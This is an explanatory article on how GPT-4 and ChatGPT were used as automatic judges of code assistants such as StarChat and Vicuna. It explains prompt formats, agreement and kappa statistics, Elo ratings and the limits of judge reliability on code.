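# GPT-4 and ChatGPT as automatic judges of code assistants: how the method works and where it fails

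## What a code assistant does and three ways to grade it

A code assistant is a language model that developers have trained to follow instructions in conversation and that programmers use for help with their work. The programmer types a request in plain words and gets back code, an explanation, or both. Whoever builds such a model has to find out whether its answers are any good, and whether the new version beats the old one. Since the spring of 2023 many developers have given part of that job to a second language model, a judge model, which takes in the answers and returns grades. OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT were the first judge models in wide use. (In the studies of 2023, "ChatGPT" as a judge means gpt-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4.)

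### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model is first trained to continue text by predicting the next piece of a very large number of documents. In those documents, a question may well be followed by another question rather than an answer. OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model trained on public code, could complete a function from a short description. But Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had to cut off its output at the next `def` or `class`, because otherwise it kept writing functions that nobody had requested.

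In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers written by hired contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" on these rankings to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward, which produced InstructGPT.

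One example from Ouyang and colleagues involves code. The prompt contains a short function that computes binomial coefficients and a question about what its list `C` is for. GPT-3, the model before tuning, continued with four multiple-choice options and no answer. InstructGPT wrote a fluent paragraph of explanation, but Ouyang and colleagues point out that it isn't quite correct. This makes grading difficult, because a grader has to understand the function to see the mistake.

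### What users ask for

Developers rarely ask code assistants for new code. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 74,998 messages that developers had sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants built into code editors. About 34.5% of the messages asked for code, but only 5.9% asked for new code; the rest of that group asked for changes and corrections. Another 24.0% reported a failure, often by pasting in an error log, 19.2% asked for information or advice, and 2.7% asked for a code review. A message could fall into more than one category.

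The proportions differ in other collections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 229,000 prompts to coding agents, which are assistants that also run commands and edit files on their own. The most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2%), followed by new code and debugging (12.1% each). At the software company JetBrains, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, counted 25.9% bug fixes and 18.9% new features. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (Silva, Dantas and Maia, 2025) covers 155 ChatGPT conversations linked from accepted code changes. They include many requests for code review and snippets, as well as requests for technical explanations and for help polishing text for web pages.

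Standard tests of coding ability consist almost entirely of adding features and fixing bugs. These tasks made up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, but less than half of the JetBrains messages. Slinko and colleagues write that it is unclear how anyone could automatically verify a plan or a code review.

### Human raters, tests and judge models

The most obvious way to grade an answer is to have a person read it. A good programmer can judge all at once whether the code looks right, whether the explanation is true and whether the answer addresses what the user wanted. This is also the slowest and most expensive method. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them, wrote instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they still had only one person label most comparisons. The contractors disagreed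 with each other about 27% of the time. They were also told to skip items outside their expertise, and most people lack the expertise to grade code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires. Raters also get tired, and someone who only reads a program can miss a bug that running it once would expose.

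Execution-based evaluation means running the code against tests and recording whether it passes. Chen and colleagues built the best-known early set, HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published problems. They ran the generated programs in a sealed environment in case any did damage. Comparing the text of an answer with a reference solution works badly for code, because two correct answers can look very different. For example, `s[::-1]` and `''.join(reversed(s))` both reverse a string in Python but share almost no text.

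Once the tests exist, running them takes little time or money and, for most programs, gives the same result every time. The work is in writing the tests and setting up the environment, and some tasks, such as collecting data from websites, are hard to test at all. Tests also miss any fault they don't trigger. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that *HumanEval+*, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%, depending on the model and the number of attempts per problem. Tests can't assess explanations, readability or the quality of advice.

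A judge model can grade code answers without a programmer or a test suite. The developer writes a prompt containing the user's request, the answer and grading instructions, and the model returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguished the formats that most later work uses. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format becomes reference-guided grading if the developer adds a reference solution to the prompt. Pairwise comparison picks up smaller differences, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of assistants. Ten assistants require 45 comparisons per question, while single-answer grading requires ten scores.

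A judge model can grade an explanation or a review as readily as a function, and it takes only seconds. In the basic set-up, however, it reads the text without running any code. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when they posed it separately but still approve a wrong answer to the same problem when grading, apparently because the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. Incorrect code could mislead a judge in the same way.

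### One small request

Suppose a user asks for a Python function `reverse(s)` that returns a string backwards, with a sentence on how it works.

One assistant answers with `return s[::-1]` and adds that this reverses the original string in place. The code is correct, but the explanation is false because Python strings cannot change and the expression builds a new one. The answer passes every sensible test, so grading by execution gives it full marks. A programmer who knows Python will object to the explanation. A judge model may also flag the error if its instructions mention explanations and it doesn't base its grade on the correct code alone.

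A second assistant writes a loop over `range(len(s) - 1, 0, -1)`, with tidy comments and a worked example in which "abc" becomes "cba". The loop stops one step early and leaves out the first character, so the function returns "cb" instead. Any test with a non-empty string would catch this. A human rater in a hurry or a judge model might miss it, because finding the error requires tracing the loop rather than relying on the worked example.

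Tests can also give misleading results. If an assistant names its function `reverse_string`, a test that calls `reverse` fails a correct program (HumanEval avoids this by supplying the function's first line). If the tests contain only plain letters, they don't show what the one-line version does to "café" when the computer stores the accent as a separate character after the "e". The reversed string then starts with the accent, which is no longer attached to any letter of the word. An expert, human or model, might point this out, but whether it counts as a defect depends on what the user has in mind, which no grader can tell from the request.

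### Turning verdicts into numbers

The usual measure for tests is pass@1, the share of problems an assistant solves with one generated answer each. One answer per problem gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 per problem and averaged. If c of the n answers to a problem pass, the chance that at least one of k answers drawn at random from them passes is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 1 this is c/n. If seven of ten answers pass on one problem and two of ten on another, pass@1 is the average of 70% and 20%, or 45%. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per problem and 70.2% when only one of 100 answers had to pass.

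To check a judge model, researchers compare its verdicts with human verdicts or test results. Agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. For pairwise comparisons, it can be calculated with or without ties. Suppose a human and a judge model each compare ten pairs of answers. Both name a winner on six pairs, and they pick the same one on five of those. Both declare a tie on one pair, and only one of them declares a tie on each of the other three. Agreement with ties is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Agreement without ties leaves out every pair that either rater called a tie, which gives 5 out of 6, or 83%. Two raters guessing at random would agree 33% of the time with ties and 50% without, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

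When the verdicts are scores, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a human scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten and a judge scores them 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though the two never give the same score and the judge is far too generous to the worst answer. A high correlation therefore shows that the judge ranks the answers much as the human does, but not whether an answer it scores 7 is good. The type of correlation matters too. If the judge's scores are instead 7, 6, 9 and 8, Pearson's coefficient, which uses the scores, is 0.6, and so is Spearman's, which uses only the ranks. Kendall's is 0.33. It is the number of pairs of answers that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

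Agreement has a worse problem, which shows up when most answers are correct. Here are invented verdicts on 100 programs:

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: "correct" | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Judge: "wrong" | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the tests on 91 of 100 programs, but a judge that approved every program without reading it would agree on 90. Of the ten wrong programs, this judge approves seven, a false acceptance rate of 70%. On harder problems, where half the programs are wrong, the same error rates would lower agreement to 64%.

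Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement. In the table, p_e is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, so kappa is 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0. If half the programs were wrong and the judge rejected half, the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

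Kappa is sensitive to small changes when one verdict is rare. If the judge had caught four wrong programs instead of three, kappa would have jumped to 0.46. For rare categories, it is still far more informative than plain agreement. Tang and colleagues' label for code review fits only 2.7% of messages, so someone who never used it would still match a careful rater on about 97% of all messages. They reported an average kappa of 0.669 between two human raters.

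*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 3.6% for an early model to 95.1% for a 2024 system. A judge that marks every answer from the 2024 system correct would agree with the tests 95% of the time.

### Why developers wanted a substitute for human raters

By early 2023 chat assistants were multiplying, and instruction-tuned models scored about the same on established benchmarks as the raw models they were built from, even though users strongly preferred the tuned ones. For example, when Zheng and colleagues tuned the raw model LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 conversations, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. The tuning had changed how the model answered open questions, which have no answer key.

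People could rate such answers, but the same study needed 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on 80 questions and six models. A small team that retrains its model every few days cannot organise that each time. GPT-4 was available for a fee per call, and because developers had trained models like it on human preferences, teams could reasonably hope that its verdicts would resemble human ones. The makers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, tried it as a judge in March 2023, and Hugging Face did the same for its coding assistant StarChat in May.

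The practice then spread quickly through software research. A count by He and colleagues found one study of it in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in roughly the first eight months of 2025. Researchers have since moved from GPT-4 and ChatGPT to newer models. In 2026 Tang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label their messages, and Slinko and colleagues used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-Sol, to grade written answers about a project's code against hidden reference answers. Baumann and colleagues compared several models' labels with human labels and kept the best model for each task. They warned that language models are not reliable annotators, but used them because the models could keep up with the constant arrival of new sessions.

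## How GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded StarChat, step by step

Hugging Face's developers introduced StarChat in the May 2023 blog post *Creating a Coding Assistant with StarCoder*, where they graded it with a method that the makers of the chatbot Vicuna had published at the end of March. They kept Vicuna's format, with two answers in one prompt and a pair of scores as the reply, and adapted its instructions for judging code.

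### The Vicuna evaluation

LMSYS, a group of students and professors from five universities, built Vicuna by training Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online. For the announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), the group had GPT-4 write difficult questions in eight categories and selected ten per category. It then collected answers to all 80 from Vicuna, the untuned LLaMA, Stanford's Alpaca (another tuned LLaMA), ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Very little of the evaluation concerned code. Programming shared a category with maths, and a copy of the group's files on Hugging Face lists seven programming tasks in that category, such as implementing a binary search and building a queue from two stacks.

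For each question, the team pasted Vicuna's answer and one competitor's answer into a template. The question came first, then the two answers under the labels "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", and then the instructions. In the general version, the team asked GPT-4 to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give each assistant an overall score from 1 to 10. GPT-4 had to put only the two scores on the first line, separated by a space, and its explanation on the next.

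Programming questions had their own template. GPT-4 had to check that the code solved the problem, was accurate and efficient, had clear comments and followed good coding practice. A score of 1 meant "no code/no sense" and 10 meant perfect. GPT-4 could read the code but not run it, and the instructions mentioned comments twice, so a program could score higher for its comments without working any better.

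The team then added up the 80 scores for each chatbot:

| Competitor | Competitor's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The announcement's headline, which credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT Quality", is based on the last row. But a share of points is a poor measure of quality. LLaMA collected 74% of Vicuna's points, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna scored at least as high as ChatGPT on only 45% of the questions. Vicuna's answers also earned 704 points next to Alpaca's but 638 next to ChatGPT's, although they were presumably the same answers each time. When a prompt contains two answers, the score for each therefore depends partly on the other.

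In a note marked by the asterisk in the headline, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team also warned that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", but gave no figures for how often GPT-4 misjudged them.

### From 115 prompts to 95.6%

StarChat began as StarCoder, a model with 16 billion parameters that the BigCode project had trained on source code in more than 80 programming languages. The developers trained it further on about 19,000 English conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection in which volunteers played both the user and the assistant. The conversations weren't limited to programming. Hugging Face's printed sample is about whether a society could exist without law. Special markers showed who was speaking and where each turn ended, and the model learned to predict only the assistant's words. This training took about 45 minutes on eight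 graphics processors.

The developers first tried standard benchmarks. On four multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness, the tuned model beat the base model by one to four percentage points. None of these tests involves writing code, and the developers concluded that the gains didn't reflect the model's ability to hold a conversation. They reported no results on HumanEval or any other benchmark that runs code.

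Instead, they built their own test set. They asked ChatGPT to write programming instructions in Python, and then requests in which a user shares faulty code and wants feedback on it. The set had 115 prompts, mostly about Python. Three quarters asked for code and one quarter for feedback on a bug. Tang and colleagues found that real users ask for code much less often.

StarChat and the base model both answered the prompts. An OpenAI model then graded the two answers side by side on a scale from 1 to 8, using a modified version of Vicuna's coding prompt. StarChat scored higher on about 110 of the 115 prompts (95.6%).

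Hugging Face doesn't say which judge produced this figure. The developers introduce the experiment as a test with ChatGPT, then write that they asked "OpenAI's models" for the ratings, and show one verdict each from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They noticed that ChatGPT tended to give scores in the middle of the range, while GPT-4 gave 1s and 8s more often. They don't report how they treated equal scores, or whether the judge also graded each pair with the answers swapped. In the example they print, StarChat's answer comes second. If it always did, a judge that favoured the second answer would have inflated the result.

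The figure is still good evidence that StarChat gave much better answers than the base model. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% confidence interval for 110 wins out of 115 is about 90% to 98%. The result also fits findings for other models. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to untuned LLaMA about as often, and when Zheng and colleagues compared six models on a later question set, LLaMA-13B had an average win rate of only 2.1% on coding. A model that only continues text is a very weak opponent for an assistant. The developers had a stronger one available, since they had found that StarCoder could act as an assistant without tuning if they gave it a long prompt of example conversations. They don't report comparing StarChat with that version, so the gain from tuning over good prompting is unknown.

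The 95.6% win rate also doesn't show how many of StarChat's programs work. Scores of 3 against 1 and 8 against 2 both count as wins, and the developers published no average scores. If the base model solved none of the problems, StarChat could have solved 100 problems or only 20 and still won 110 comparisons, by making tidier attempts at the rest. Running the code would have distinguished these cases. Human labels on the same pairs would have shown whether programmers preferred the same answers as the judge. The developers had neither, and wrote that they still had a lot to learn about calibrating such results with humans.

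### One comparison in full

The example that the developers printed is a request for a Python function called `reverse_string` that takes a string and returns it reversed.

The base model's answer is muddled and never produces a function. It sets the documentation of a function that doesn't exist, then ends its own turn and generates the user's next message. Continuing as the assistant, it writes that it will use the keyword `var`, which Python doesn't have, and outputs `strvar := arg`, a syntax error on a line by itself.

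StarChat's answer contains a function, a usage example and a short note. The Chinese edition of the post, Hugging Face's *使用 StarCoder 创建一个编程助手*, prints the function in full. The function starts with an empty list, inserts each character of the string in turn at the front with `output.insert(0,char)`, and joins the list into a string. This reverses the string correctly, but it is slow for long strings.

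GPT-4 gave the base model 4 out of 8 and StarChat 7. The order is clearly right, although 4 is generous for an answer that GPT-4 itself described as incomplete and not a working solution. In its comments on StarChat, GPT-4 praised "the slicing method used to reverse the string" and suggested explaining it better, but StarChat's code contains no slicing. Slicing would be `s[::-1]`, the usual short solution in Python, and GPT-4 may have described that solution instead of the one in the prompt. It also criticized repetition in the examples, although there is only one example.

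ChatGPT gave the base model 8 and StarChat 7, but wrote that StarChat's solution was "more accurate, efficient, and readable" and correctly described how the code builds a list and joins it. ChatGPT's explanation also mentions that the base model failed to do the task, so the mistake is in the scores, although Hugging Face comments that ChatGPT seems to have missed this failure. ChatGPT even credited the base model's faulty `:=` line as an effort to keep up with new features of Python.

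A program that collects scores reads only the first line of each reply. With GPT-4 as the judge, it would record this prompt as a win for StarChat, and with ChatGPT, as a win for the base model. But in their explanations, both judges preferred StarChat, and ChatGPT described StarChat's code more accurately. So a judge can explain a comparison well but score it badly, or give a sensible score with a false explanation. One example that the developers picked can't show how often either happens.

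Both judges also missed a real error. StarChat's note claims that the separator used to join the letters doesn't matter because the string has no spaces. But the example string, "hello world", has a space, and any non-empty separator would appear between all the letters of the result.

The code may have a more serious fault. In both editions of the post, the function's lines are indented inconsistently, so the code would not run in Python. The blog's formatting may have caused this, in which case StarChat's original indentation was fine. If StarChat wrote it that way, GPT-4 and ChatGPT both approved a program that can't run. Running the original answer would show which explanation is right.

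### Why the explanation should come first

A language model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Each new token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written, and on nothing that comes later. Call the prompt x, the scores s and the explanation e. If the scores come first, the probability of a particular reply is

P(s | x) × P(e | x, s).

The explanation doesn't appear in the first factor, so it cannot influence the scores. The scores do appear in the second factor, so they can influence the explanation, and a model that has just written a high score has some reason to go on and justify it. If the explanation comes first, the probability is

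P(e | x) × P(s | x, e),

and the scores can depend on everything in the explanation.

The model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a score that comes first is not a random guess. But any checking the model does in writing after that, such as tracing a loop line by line, can't change the score. In the `reverse_string` example, ChatGPT wrote "8 7" before it described the base model's failure. If it had written the explanation first, it would have stated that StarChat's answer was better before giving the scores.

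Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, measured the effect of asking for the explanation first. Three of the researchers compared ChatGPT's and Vicuna's answers to the 80 Vicuna questions, and their majority verdict of win, tie or loss served as the standard. GPT-4 matched this verdict on 52.7% of the questions with the original template and on 56.5% with the explanation first. ChatGPT improved from 44.4% to 52.6%, and its kappa rose from 0.06, hardly better than chance, to 0.23. In either order, 80 comparisons cost $2.00 with GPT-4 and $0.10 with ChatGPT. On 80 questions, however, GPT-4's improvement amounts to about three verdicts, which could easily be luck, and ChatGPT's to six or seven. Only seven of the questions are programming tasks, so the experiment also can't show how much the change helps with code.

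The Vicuna team had already written a maths template, in the files on Hugging Face, in which they told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself, then check both solutions step by step before giving the scores. But they still asked for the scores first in their code template, which StarChat's developers adapted.

Later prompts usually have the better order, with the reasoning before the score. The grading prompt in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) explicitly requires the score to come after the reasoning. The code-judging prompt in *Coding Triangle* (2025) has the judge analyse a solution to a competition problem and then give a 1 if it is correct and fast enough, or a 0 if not. Some researchers ask for no explanation. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded maths answers by returning only a rating and the word "Correct"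 or "Incorrect". Many newer judges are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their visible reply. Even a score on the first line of that reply can therefore be based on written reasoning, although the developer may not be able to read it.

### Setting up a judge and reading its verdict

The StarChat and Vicuna evaluations used pairwise comparison, but their judges scored each of the two answers instead of naming a winner. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who included most of the Vicuna team, published revised prompts for each form of judging and used them on MT-Bench, a new set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up question.

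The judge's instructions for **pairwise comparison** are to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the assistants' names. The judge explains its view of the two answers, then ends with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. A program searches the reply for the double brackets, which distinguish the verdict from other uses of the letters in the explanation, and records the letter inside. If the judge doesn't follow the format, the program can't record a verdict. In one test, this happened with 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and none of GPT-4's.

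The prompt for **single-answer grading** again has the judge explain its assessment before giving a rating from 1 to 10 in the same kind of brackets. An assistant's MT-Bench score is the average of 160 ratings, one for each of its answers to 80 questions and 80 follow-ups. GPT-4 gave itself 8.99, ChatGPT 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. Developers can turn such ratings into comparisons by picking the higher-rated answer as the winner, but this produces many ties because there are only ten possible ratings. Zheng and colleagues also expected ratings to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a developer changes the judge model. In a pairwise prompt, the judge can compare the two answers with each other, but when it grades a single answer, it has to rely on its own standard for what each rating means.

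The prompts for **reference-guided grading** tell the judge to start by comparing the answers with the reference solution and correcting any mistakes.

To grade two-turn conversations, Zheng and colleagues first put each turn in a separate prompt, but GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer that a follow-up question referred to. They got better results by showing it the whole conversation and telling it to focus on the second question. The same problem arises with code assistants, because a judge can't grade the reply to "now make it handle empty input" without seeing the code that the reply changes.

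Three years later, the basic design has changed little. The prompt for comparing programs in *SciNav* (2026), a study of an AI agent for scientific coding, repeats several of MT-Bench's sentences word for word. The judge has to analyse the differences between two programs, rate each from 1 to 10 and name the better one. A script can then flag any reply in which the ratings conflict with the named winner. ChatGPT's verdict on `reverse_string` would probably have failed this check. Cloud companies now offer judging as a ready-made service. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* has templates for grading single answers and for comparing pairs, and AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* documents prompts for using that model as a judge, with ratings on a five-point scale.

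With so many scales in use, a bare score means little. A 7 is close to the top of StarChat's scale and well short of the top of Vicuna's. To put scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the range:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

On a scale from 0 to 1, StarChat's 7 becomes 6/7, or 0.86, while a 7 from the Vicuna template becomes 6/9, or 0.67. Rescaling doesn't correct for a judge's biases, such as ChatGPT's tendency to give scores in the middle of the range.

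Repeating an evaluation also requires the judge's exact version and settings. Zheng and colleagues produced their printed examples with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and warned that later versions might not reproduce them. When Wang and colleagues needed only one reply per prompt, they set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Hugging Face gives neither the version nor the temperature for StarChat's judges.

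### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest summary of many comparisons is a win rate, but researchers define it in several ways. Suppose assistant A wins W_A comparisons, assistant B wins W_B, and T are ties. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, uses a formula that counts each tie as half a win:

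win rate of A = (W_A + T/2) / (W_A + W_B + T) × 100.

Others leave ties out and calculate W_A / (W_A + W_B), or count a tie as a full win. The Vicuna team's 45% against ChatGPT counts ties as full wins, since it includes all 36 of the 80 questions on which Vicuna did at least as well as ChatGPT. The team didn't publish how many were ties, but if there were 12, Vicuna won 24 questions and lost 44. The same verdicts would then give a win rate of 37.5% with ties as half wins and 35.3% without ties.

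When comparing more than two assistants, a developer can average each one's win rates against all the others. This average can hide a clear difference between two strong models. On MT-Bench's coding questions, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly equal average win rates, at 56.3% and 55.0%. Zheng and colleagues explain that both models failed some of the hard questions, and that GPT-4 was still significantly better when the two were compared directly.

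Comparing every assistant with the same reference model requires fewer comparisons, because each new assistant adds only one per question. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) describes how AlpacaEval does this, using GPT-4 or a similar model to compare each candidate's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put all the assistants on one scale even if some of them have never met. Each assistant has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a comparison. The expected score of A against B is

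E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After each comparison, A's rating changes to

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With K = 32, an assistant that leads by 200 points gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected result. Because the updates happen one after another, the final ratings depend slightly on the order of the comparisons. Fitting all the ratings at once, with what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, avoids this.

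The verdicts can come from people or from a judge model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, from June 2023, reports Elo ratings from 42,000 human votes alongside average MT-Bench scores from GPT-4. GPT-4's Elo rating was 1227 and ChatGPT's was 1130. The 97-point difference predicts that GPT-4 would win about 64% of their comparisons, counting ties as half wins. The two measures mostly put the models in a similar order. One exception is Anthropic's Claude-v1, which had a slightly lower MT-Bench score than ChatGPT, 7.90 against 7.94, even though its Elo rating was 48 points higher.

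The Elo formula also works backwards, from a win rate to a difference in ratings:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(E_A / (1 − E_A)).

StarChat's 95.6% corresponds to a lead of about 535 points over its base model. On the June leaderboard, only 401 points separated GPT-4 at the top from untuned LLaMA-13B at the bottom. The judges and questions differed, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but a lead of that size leaves very little room to measure further progress. If a new version of StarChat beat the base model on 112 prompts instead of 110, the developers couldn't tell whether it had improved. They would learn much more by having the judge compare the new version with the old one.

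## How often judges agree with human raters

The best-known figure for the reliability of judge models comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time on MT-Bench. Only ten of the benchmark's 80 two-turn questions are about coding, and the paper gives no separate agreement figure for them. Later studies of programming tasks have mostly found weaker agreement, and how much weaker depends heavily on what the judge had to grade and whose opinion counted as correct.

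### One study, two figures

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions for each of eight categories, such as coding, maths and writing. Six models answered them: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Each of the 58 raters compared anonymous pairs of answers to at least 20 questions, voting separately on the first and second turns. They earned $20 for 20 questions and could skip up to five if they weren't confident. Their instructions closely matched GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions, such as those on maths and reasoning, they could look at a reference solution.

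GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted its verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. These are the results for the first turn:

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

On the second turn, GPT-4's figures were the same, but two humans agreed 67% of the time with ties and 82% without.

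The columns differ so much because ties are common. The 66% covers 1,343 comparisons, while the 85% covers only the 859 in which both GPT-4 and the human named a winner. These figures imply that GPT-4 and the human chose the same winner in about 54% of all comparisons and both declared a tie in about 12%. Most of their disagreements were about whether to declare a tie. In about 24% of comparisons, one declared a tie and the other named a winner, while they chose opposite winners in only about 10%.

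Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Without ties, ChatGPT agreed with the voters 83% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, agreement was 54% for ChatGPT and 64% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's verdicts depended more on the order of the answers than GPT-4's did, so more of its comparisons became ties and were excluded from the 83% figure.

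Agreement also depends on how far apart the compared models' win rates are. GPT-4 and humans agreed about 70% of the time, excluding ties, on pairs of models with similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time on pairs that were far apart. Agreement rises partly because large differences in quality are easier to see, and partly because two raters who usually favor the same model will often agree by chance. If a human and a judge each prefer the stronger model's answer on 95% of questions, and their exceptions are independent, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of questions. A judge that always picked the stronger model without reading the answers would agree with the human on 95%. If the models were evenly matched, both figures would be 50%.

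Even if human raters had agreed with nearly all of the judge's verdicts on StarChat and its much weaker base model, the judge could still have been unreliable at comparing two versions of StarChat.

When a rater and GPT-4 disagreed, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But a fluent explanation may persuade people even when it is wrong, and the experiment can't rule this out because it included no deliberately false explanations.

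### Weaker agreement on code

Hugging Face, which had used an OpenAI model to grade StarChat, soon checked such grades against human ones. For *Can foundation models label data like humans?* (2023), the data company Scale AI provided human ratings of four open models, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B, OpenAssistant-12B and Dolly-12B, on 327 prompts. Raters compared two answers at a time on a scale from 1 (the first was much better) to 8 (the second was much better), with 4 or 5 meaning they were nearly equal. GPT-4 used the same scale.

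GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the four models in the same order, with similar Elo ratings. Vicuna came first with 1140 points from the humans and 1134 from GPT-4, and Dolly came last with 802 and 812. On individual comparisons, however, their ratings were only loosely correlated, at 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.55 for creative writing, 0.46 for common-sense reasoning, 0.44 for answering questions, 0.40 for summarising and 0.33 for writing code from a description. Errors partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, so a judge can rank four quite different models correctly even if its individual verdicts are unreliable.

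Hugging Face's explanation is that people are better than GPT-4 at noticing factual mistakes, which matter more in code than in brainstorming. That is plausible, but only 25 of the prompts were about coding. Four models form six pairs, so there were presumably 150 coding comparisons on those 25 prompts. If all 150 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.18 to 0.47. If the six comparisons on each prompt provided no more information than one, it would run from about −0.08 to 0.64, which includes the figure for brainstorming. The real uncertainty is somewhere in between. Agreement was highest on the most open-ended tasks, which gives the claim about code some support, but 25 prompts are too few to establish how large the difference is. GPT-4 also had to give its rating before its explanation, which may have hurt it most on tasks that require checking.

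Hugging Face then added answers written by trained people to GPT-4's comparisons. GPT-4 ranked them below three of the models:

| | Elo rating from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 1148 |
| Koala-13B | 1097 |
| OpenAssistant-12B | 985 |
| Human writers | 940 |
| Dolly-12B | 824 |

One prompt asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. The human wrote "Fiction". Koala wrote a paragraph that wrongly described the novel's heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with "her". GPT-4 gave Koala the strongest possible preference and called its answer more detailed and accurate. Hugging Face suspected that GPT-4 favoured the style of models trained on output from models like itself. But the rankings from Scale AI's raters don't include the human answers, so nobody knows how people would have ranked them. Someone who wanted to learn about the novel might well have found "Fiction"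 unhelpful.

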